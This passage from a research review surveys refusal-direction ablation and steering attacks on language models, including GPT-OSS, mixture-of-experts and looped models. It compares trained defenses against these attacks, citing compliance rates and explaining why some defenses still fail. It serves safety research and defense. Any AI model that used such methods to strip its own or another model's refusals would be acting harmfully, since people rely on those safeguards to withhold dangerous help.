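| Original, held fixed | None | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | From the end of the prompt | 39% |
| Original, held fixed | From the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| Removed | From the end of the prompt | 70% |
| Rewritten while steering | From the end of the prompt | 94% |
| Rewritten while steering | None | 48% |

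Compliance varied by layer, and the table gives the highest rates. When the original reasoning is kept, the model still processes text that led it to refuse, and it usually refuses even though the subtraction pushes it toward compliance. When the model writes new reasoning under the same intervention, the text and the activations both push it toward compliance.

The paper concludes that the activations and the chain of thought together maintain refusal. The 48% in the last row supports this, since the rewritten text had a large effect even after the researchers stopped changing the activations. But the 94% shows that one direction at one layer was enough to control refusal in this model, provided it could influence the reasoning as well as the reply.

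The 70% is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as evidence that the original reasoning counteracts steering, but they didn't test the model with its reasoning skipped and no steering applied. If the model refuses less often when it can't reason, some of that compliance would have occurred without steering. The difference between 39% and 43% is also too small to mean much, because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test replies.

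### The GPT-OSS result

Reblitz-Richardson reported a much more negative result in September 2026. The experiment ablated three directions in GPT-OSS 20B, one at a time, and tested the model on varied harmful requests that it normally refuses and that had played no part in computing the directions:

- The direction from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals with the output still coherent.
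- The direction from the last reasoning token reversed none.
- The direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model, but other experiments suggest this is too strong. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that ablating a direction made GPT-OSS comply more often with requests it had refused. It computed directions from prompts the model consistently refused or answered, averaging activations over several tokens at the end of the prompt or over all the reasoning. The effect was less reliable than in ordinary chat models, and across the four models tested, scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%.

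Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, got a far larger effect by subtracting a difference in means at a single layer of GPT-OSS. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10% to 94%. However, their chat template opened the final reply directly, so the model skipped its reasoning.

GPT-OSS therefore has a layer that supplies an effective refusal direction, at least when the model answers without reasoning first. The missing reasoning is the obvious explanation for the gap between 94% and 4%, but Marbut and colleagues subtracted a vector instead of ablating a direction, used different prompts and ran a compressed version of the model. A better test would apply one direction in the same way with reasoning on and off.

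Marbut and colleagues skipped the reasoning because the standard search scores a candidate direction by the first token the model would write, and a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced next-word predictions through the layers of a reasoning model. In the late layers, openers such as "Okay" rose toward the top of the predictions whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer. A first-token score could therefore reject a direction that would have changed the final reply.

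Reasoning models don't always resist ablation. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) ablated a direction taken from layer 25 of 40 in Qwen3 14B, and the model then complied with 91% of harmful requests. GPT-OSS may be harder to control because OpenAI trained it to recall and apply safety policies in its chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that the distilled DeepSeek models have no documented training like this. But GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

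### Mixture-of-experts models

GPT-OSS is also a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 32 experts, which are separate MLP blocks, and a small network called a router picks four of them for each token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by a probability p from the router:

MLP output = sum of p(expert) × expert(x), over the selected experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts' combined output still goes into the residual stream, so a direction from one layer should work much as it does in a dense model, whichever experts contributed.

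Marbut and colleagues confirmed this in three models. They repeated the search with each system prompt in place and subtracted the chosen vector at its source layer. The table shows compliance with 100 harmful requests before and after the subtraction.

| Model | No system prompt | Short instruction to refuse | Longer safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10% → 94% | 0% → 66% | 0% → 83% |
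| Mixtral 8x7B | 46% → 92% | 8% → 77% | 6% → 77% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 64% → 90% | 35% → 94% | 52% → 93% |

For each model, the search chose the same layer under all three system prompts, between about 50% and 63% of the way through the model. These depths are well within the range for dense models. The OLMoE result is weaker evidence than the others because OLMoE often complied without any intervention.

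The researchers then tested whether individual experts account for the effect. They forced the model to run each expert on every prompt, computed a difference in means from that expert's output alone, and subtracted it. When the search covered all layers, one expert's direction produced on average 78% as much compliance as the full stream's direction. When the search was limited to the layer and token position that worked best for the full stream, the figure fell to 54%.

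Subtracting the requests each model complied with even without intervention lowers these percentages to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, the single-expert direction from the best full-stream layer had no useful effect. With no system prompt, the model complied with about 45% of requests, compared with 46% for the unmodified model.

So the best layer for measuring refusal in the full stream may not contain the experts that contribute most to refusal. Single-expert directions performed especially badly at the fixed layer when GPT-OSS or Mixtral had a safety prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries the system prompt's influence while the experts hold refusal learned in training, but they didn't test attention separately.

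Researchers have also looked for "safety experts", which the router selects more often for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. GPT-OSS was the only model in which directions from these experts clearly worked better for steering than directions from randomly chosen experts. An expert can be active on harmful prompts just because it helps process their subject matter.

### Open models released in 2026

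*From Latents to Wires* tested directional ablation on two open models from 2026. Qwen3.5 4B combines different kinds of attention block, and GLM-4.7-Flash is a 31-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that can run with reasoning on or off. The test covered only refusals to write fictional adult content. For each model, the researchers computed directions from five or six refused prompts and matched prompts that the model answered, then selected one direction and ablated it at every layer and token.

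Qwen3.5 still refused one of the six original prompts and one of ten new ones. With reasoning off, GLM refused none of the original prompts, but some refusal remained on the new ones. With reasoning on, it refused none in either set. General benchmark scores stayed at their original level in all three cases.

The GLM result shows that a reasoning model with a mixture-of-experts design can have an effective refusal direction while it reasons. It is weak evidence of how reliable that direction is, because a model that refused a quarter of such requests would answer ten in a row about 6% of the time. Post-training may also make models less likely to refuse adult fiction than requests for dangerous help, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one for GPT-OSS.

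### Running the same layers in loops

In an ordinary model, "layer 20" refers both to a stage of the computation and to a particular set of weights. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, separate the two by applying one block of weights f again and again:

state after loop k + 1 = f(state after loop k, input)

In October 2026, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied two families of such models. The Ouro models run their whole stack of layers four times. Anyone running one can choose fewer loops to save computation without changing a single weight. These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning:

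| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 17% | 62% | 31% |
| 2 | 71% | 6% | 21% | 69% |
| 3 | 86% | 7% | 5% | 79% |
| 4 | 87% | 5% | 4% | 78% |

The researchers excluded incoherent replies from the refusal and help figures. This left only 98 of 260 replies to harmful prompts at one loop, so the row for two loops is better evidence, because they kept 99% of replies there. With two loops, the model still solved most of the math problems it could solve at full depth, but it gave harmful help about five times as often.

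After one loop, a probe on Ouro's state could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four loops. Li and Harris found a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing when a Llama model skipped layers, but skipping a layer also takes its weights out of use. Ouro uses all its weights even when it runs only one loop, so refusal depends on running enough loops as well as on the weights.

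The refusal direction also changes from loop to loop. The cosine similarity between the direction computed after one loop and the full-depth direction was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The same weights can evidently produce different refusal directions on different loops.

Azizi and colleagues then removed the refusal direction at full depth:

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | After removing the direction |
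|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 95% | 13% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 98% | 75% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 95% | 89% |

In Ouro-1.4B, harmful compliance rose from 5% to 85%, so the model was answering harmful requests rather than producing nonsense. The two models with reasoning training mostly kept refusing, similar to the results for other reasoning models, but two models are too few to show that reasoning is the cause.

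The removed direction may control only the wording of a refusal, like the late-layer directions that the standard search excludes. The researchers measured it at the end of a loop, and after the last loop the model converts that state directly into next-word probabilities. Blocking the usual opening of a refusal could be enough to make a model continue with a harmful answer.

In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, adding the direction after one loop raised refusals of harmful requests from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. A random direction of the same length did not restore the gap between harmful and harmless requests. In the other two models, adding the direction raised both kinds of refusal by similar amounts, so it did not restore the ability to refuse selectively.

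The researchers also gave safety training to Huginn, a looped model with a different design, and it too lost refusals at low depth. It gave harmful help on 3% of requests at 32 loops and 19% at four. Ordinary models may behave differently. Removing two of the 28 layers from the dense model Qwen3 1.7B reduced its math performance by more than a third, but narrowed the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts by only about a tenth.

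### What a failed search shows

A single successful, coherent intervention shows that a model has an effective refusal direction under the conditions of the test, whereas a failure shows only that the directions tried did not work with that intervention. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, Reblitz-Richardson edited the refusal direction out of one layer's weights and cut refusals only from 90% to 47.5%, but Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals by ablating a direction throughout the model. Someone who had only the first result might have concluded that Llama's refusal doesn't depend on a single direction.

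The GPT-OSS experiment tested three directions in a space with 2,880 dimensions. Other layers, other prompts, optimization, or several directions at once might remove refusal while leaving the text coherent. It's also possible that no direction does this when GPT-OSS reasons.

Researchers could make that last possibility more convincing by optimizing directions from many starting points, at every layer, with the final reply as the measure of success. They would also need to show that the same procedure finds a working direction when the model skips its reasoning. If the procedure then failed repeatedly with reasoning on, a poor search method would be a less likely explanation. This wouldn't be proof, because no search can test every direction.

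### Closed frontier models

Outside researchers can't search for a refusal layer in the leading closed models, because they lack white-box access. They also can't fully repeat the chain-of-thought experiments on these models, because, as *Beyond a Single Direction* points out, companies don't release the models' reasoning in unaltered form.

Marbut and colleagues expect their results to carry over to full-size mixture-of-experts models, and they included GPT-OSS because it probably shares important safety training with OpenAI's closed models. That is reasonable, but the results for GPT-OSS conflict. The standard method controlled the model almost completely when it answered immediately, but hardly at all in Reblitz-Richardson's test. A closed model that reasons before every reply could resemble either case.

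Refusal rates measured through a website or paid interface can't settle the question either. A hosted service may run separate filters on requests and replies, so a user who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model produced it, let alone which layer it depended on.

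## Can training remove the weak point?

Directional ablation works when someone can find a refusal direction and the model needs that direction to refuse. Researchers have tried to remove one of these conditions with further training, and several methods make ablation much less effective in some models. But a retrained model may have a new refusal direction at another layer, so the evidence for a defense depends heavily on whether anyone searched the model again after training.

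### Training with the direction removed

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak moved activations in three chat models roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A model that could refuse without this component should therefore resist both jailbreaks and ablation.

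To train such a model, the researchers fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations about half the time. They recomputed the direction every few steps because training changes the activations. They also mixed in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The table shows how often harmful requests got a harmful reply when they removed the direction. The middle column is for models trained on the same data with the direction left in place.

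| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 44% | 19% |

In Llama, almost all of the improvement came from removing the direction during training. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training accounted for about two-thirds of it.

The method had little effect on capability. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 1 point. Mistral answered 88% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 92%, while the other two models hardly changed. But the training data included 150 prompts from the same collection as this test, so the models could refuse other harmless prompts more often.

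With the direction removed, the retrained Llama model still tended to open its replies in a friendly tone, as the original did, and then refused. The direction apparently still influenced the opening, but the model could now refuse without it.

Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction computed for each layer at that layer, so they didn't need to search for a single best layer. They don't say whether they recomputed these directions on the finished model before testing it.

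### Why the search has to start again

Suppose a model's refusals depend on a direction that is strongest at layer 12. After defensive training, they depend on a perpendicular direction that is strongest at layer 18. Ablating the old direction now has no effect, and the model still refuses 95% of harmful requests. Ablating the new direction cuts that to 5%. A test that ablated only the old direction would make the defense look almost perfect, even though the training had only moved the weak point.

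Anyone attacking a released model can compute directions from that model, so a fair test must do so too, at every layer and token position. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran such a test on six published defenses and one of their own, using eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each defended model, they computed new directions and chose the layer whose direction best removed refusal without damaging the replies too much.

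The table shows the average harm scores a classifier gave Qwen2.5 7B, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). INSEP is the researchers' own method.

| Attack | Original model | Trained with the direction removed | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Setting the component to its harmless average | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Removing several directions | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
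| Automated search over attack settings | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Forcing the reply to open helpfully | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Training with the direction removed gave this model little protection, and three of the five attacks worked better than before. Brugere and colleagues also combined harm, reply quality and general knowledge into one score, and five of the eight models scored worse with the 2024 method than with no defense. The method improved the score of Mistral 7B, the only kind of model that both teams tested.

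These results don't show that the fresh search alone exposed the weakness, because the models, training settings and attacks also differed from those in 2024. The researchers ran every defense at its default settings. When they tuned five of the seven methods on Qwen2.5 7B, most scores improved, by as much as 0.32 out of 1. They also had an interest in their own method doing well. A cleaner test would attack one defended model with both the old direction and a new one.

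The benchmark also shows why a low harm score isn't enough. One defense cut the harm score of Llama-3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. After another defense, a Gemma model gave a direct answer only 17% of the time.

### Teaching longer refusals

Chat models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this habit concentrates the refusal signal in one direction, much as Labunets later argued. They trained three models on 4,289 longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Each refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason.

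These researchers searched again in each retrained model. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and token position, removed each candidate from the weights, and kept the one that lowered refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. They scored whole replies, which was important because first-token scoring would misclassify a refusal that opens with an overview as compliance.

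| Model | Original: refusals before and after ablation | Retrained: refusals before and after ablation | MMLU before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 47.5% → 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 65.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 60.9% → 59.6% |

Ablation also lowered MMLU by about 5 points in the retrained Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with about 1 point in the originals. An attacker would therefore get fewer harmful answers and a less capable model.

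This is good evidence that the training did more than move a single direction to a new layer. However, the judge only sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a "refusal" here is any safe reply. After ablation, a model that has learned to begin with a neutral overview might write only the overview. That would keep dangerous details from the user, but it would not show that the decision to refuse had survived.

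Abu Shairah and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, but there is reason to expect some. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on ordinary refusals and harmless conversations, its refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming rose from 11% to 24%.

The search also removed only one direction at a time. If longer refusals spread the signal over several dimensions, as the researchers intended, the obvious next test is to remove several directions together. Brugere and colleagues used such an attack, but their benchmark didn't include this defense.

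### More neurons, same direction

Two papers from August 2026 that share five authors try to spread refusal over more of the model. Both work with neurons, here meaning single units inside an MLP block.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, first estimate how much each neuron supports refusal. They use the refusal loss L, which is higher when the model finds a refusal less likely, and estimate how L would change if they switched off a neuron with activation a:

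change in L ≈ −a × (slope of L with respect to a)

If a neuron's activation is 2 and the slope of the loss with respect to that activation is −0.3, switching off the neuron raises the loss by about 0.6, so the neuron supports refusal. During training, the researchers switch off thousands of the highest-scoring neurons, along with a changing random selection of the rest, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. They switch all the neurons back on after training.

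In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026; not the Li team that compared safety regions) switch off the neurons that respond most distinctively to harmful prompts and collect the requests that the model then stops refusing. They train the model to prefer its original refusals to the harmful replies it gave to those requests, but freeze the updates tied to the original neurons so that other parts of the model have to learn this preference.

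Both teams recomputed their attacks on each retrained model. One attack switched off about 3,700 safety-related neurons, and another removed a single refusal direction throughout the model. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests then received a harmful reply.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B: neurons off | Qwen2.5 7B: direction removed | Llama-3.2 3B: neurons off | Llama-3.2 3B: direction removed |
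|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 96% | 56% | 42% |
| Ordinary safety training | 78% | 94% | 7% | 18% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3% | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | 8% | 93% | 4% | 12% |

In Qwen, both methods made the model highly resistant to losing neurons but barely protected it against ablation, which removes a single direction. Xie and colleagues also repeatedly found and removed the most important remaining neurons until refusal had weakened by a set amount, which took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the retrained one. The training therefore spread refusal over many more neurons, but removing one direction still defeated it on 92% of requests.

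Spreading the refusal signal across many neurons doesn't protect it from ablation if they all write along the same direction, which even neurons in different blocks can do. Suppose one neuron writes 10 units along the refusal direction, and after training, 100 neurons write 0.1 units each. Switching off half of those neurons leaves 5 units, which may be enough for a refusal. Ablating the direction removes all 10 units, both before and after training.

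Neither training method rewards the replacement neurons for writing along different directions. To resist ablation, a model would need signals along several directions, and later layers that can produce a refusal in response to any one of them.

The Llama results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Ablation was already less reliable in this model, and ordinary safety training alone cut ablation's success rate from 42% to 18%. Neither paper describes reselecting the best source layer for the ablation test, so some of the remaining improvement could have occurred because the direction moved to another layer.

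Neither method did much harm on the reported tests. Over-refusal in Qwen rose from 4.0% to 4.8% with either method, and scores on school science and mathematics questions went up. But much of the resistance to losing neurons came from the extra training data. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen on the same data with no neurons switched off, or with only one of the two kinds of switching off, the neuron attack succeeded on 7% to 12% of requests, compared with 3% for the full method.

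### Hiding the signal from the search

INSEP takes a different approach and tries to make the difference in means useless. It trains the model to reduce how well the refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If p is an activation's component along the direction, the separation is

d = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

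If the means are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, d is 64/8, or 8. If training brings the means to 5 and 4 and leaves the variances unchanged, d falls to 1/8. At each step, the researchers select the prompts that are easiest to separate and recompute the direction. They also penalize the model for departing from its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests.

On Qwen2.5 7B, INSEP cut the average harm score across the five attacks from 0.50 to 0.08. Over-refusal rose from about 5% to 6%, and the MMLU score stayed the same. INSEP also had the best combined score, averaged over the attacks, on all eight models.

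Still, a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones has to represent the difference somewhere. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have a component of 5 along some direction, the other half have −5, and harmless prompts have 0. Both groups average 0, so the difference in means along this direction is 0. But a later layer can respond to the size of the component, whatever its sign, and trigger a refusal. Ablating the direction would set every component to 0 and stop those refusals.

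An optimization search like Wollschläger and colleagues' might find such a direction even though averaging can't. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimizes directions on the defended model. Most of the prompts they used to compute attack directions were also among INSEP's training prompts. They describe their method as making attacks harder but not impossible, which is a fair reading of the results.

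### Tying recognition to refusal

HARC addresses a different weakness, the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. Chua and colleagues measure how closely activations align with the harmfulness direction at the end of the message, and with the refusal direction at the end of the template. For harmful prompts, training reduces

loss = max(0, m − harm alignment) + max(0, m − refusal alignment)

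where m is a target value. If m is 0.5, the harm alignment is 0.6 and the refusal alignment is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, training penalizes any positive alignment. The researchers apply the same idea to the tokens of the reply, because the harm signal often reappears as the model writes. Other parts of the training preserve the model's normal answers to harmless prompts and teach explicit refusals.

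They tested the method against four kinds of jailbreak prompt:

| Measure | Llama-3.1 8B: before and after | Qwen2.5 7B: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average jailbreak success | 43% → 9% | 63% → 13% |
| Success of requests disguised as code | 35% → 29% | 42% → 34% |
| Over-refusal, first test | 11% → 4% | 9% → 3% |
| Over-refusal, second test | 7% → 8% | 9% → 4% |
| Average capability score | 67% → 67% | 71% → 72% |

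Requests disguised as code remained the hardest to stop because they produce little harm signal to connect to a refusal. The method worked well against the other jailbreaks, with almost no downside in these tests.

Chua and colleagues didn't test ablation, because they consider only attackers who send prompts. Their method repeatedly recomputes its directions and reselects its layers during training, but it doesn't search for a way to attack the finished model. The training also made the harmfulness and refusal directions more similar in the late layers. That could make ablation easier if removing one direction now weakens both signals, but finding out would require a new search on the finished model.

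### When someone can remove refusal

Resistance to ablation doesn't make a model safe from people who have its weights, because they can also retrain it. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC. Brugere and colleagues treat harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat and didn't test INSEP against it. Freezing a model's safety layers protects refusal only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to keep those layers frozen.

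Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one protection that doesn't rely on refusal. If a model never learned how to carry out a particular attack, removing its refusals won't teach it how. This protection remains when people copy the weights, so it is especially relevant to open models.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge can make the model less useful, because much of that knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology, chemistry or computer security. A capable model may still work out the missing steps from what it has learned, and users can supply them through documents in the prompt or further training. Filtering also doesn't help much against harassment or fraud, which require little specialized knowledge.

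Developers can instead try to erase knowledge after training, but the model may keep traces that let retraining restore it, as Guo and colleagues found when erasing facts.

A company that keeps its weights private can also screen requests and replies with a separate classifier. Brugere and colleagues list usage limits, monitoring and the ability to withdraw access as further options. Users can't switch these measures off, so the classifier may still block the reply if the model fails to refuse.

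Classifiers make mistakes too, and Llama Guard 3 missed most of the persuasion jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested. A stricter classifier would catch more but would probably also block more legitimate requests.

These outside checks also protect only the hosted service. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open model, but anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out, and so can anyone who steals a private model's weights. Once copies of the weights circulate, the developer cannot monitor their use or take them back.
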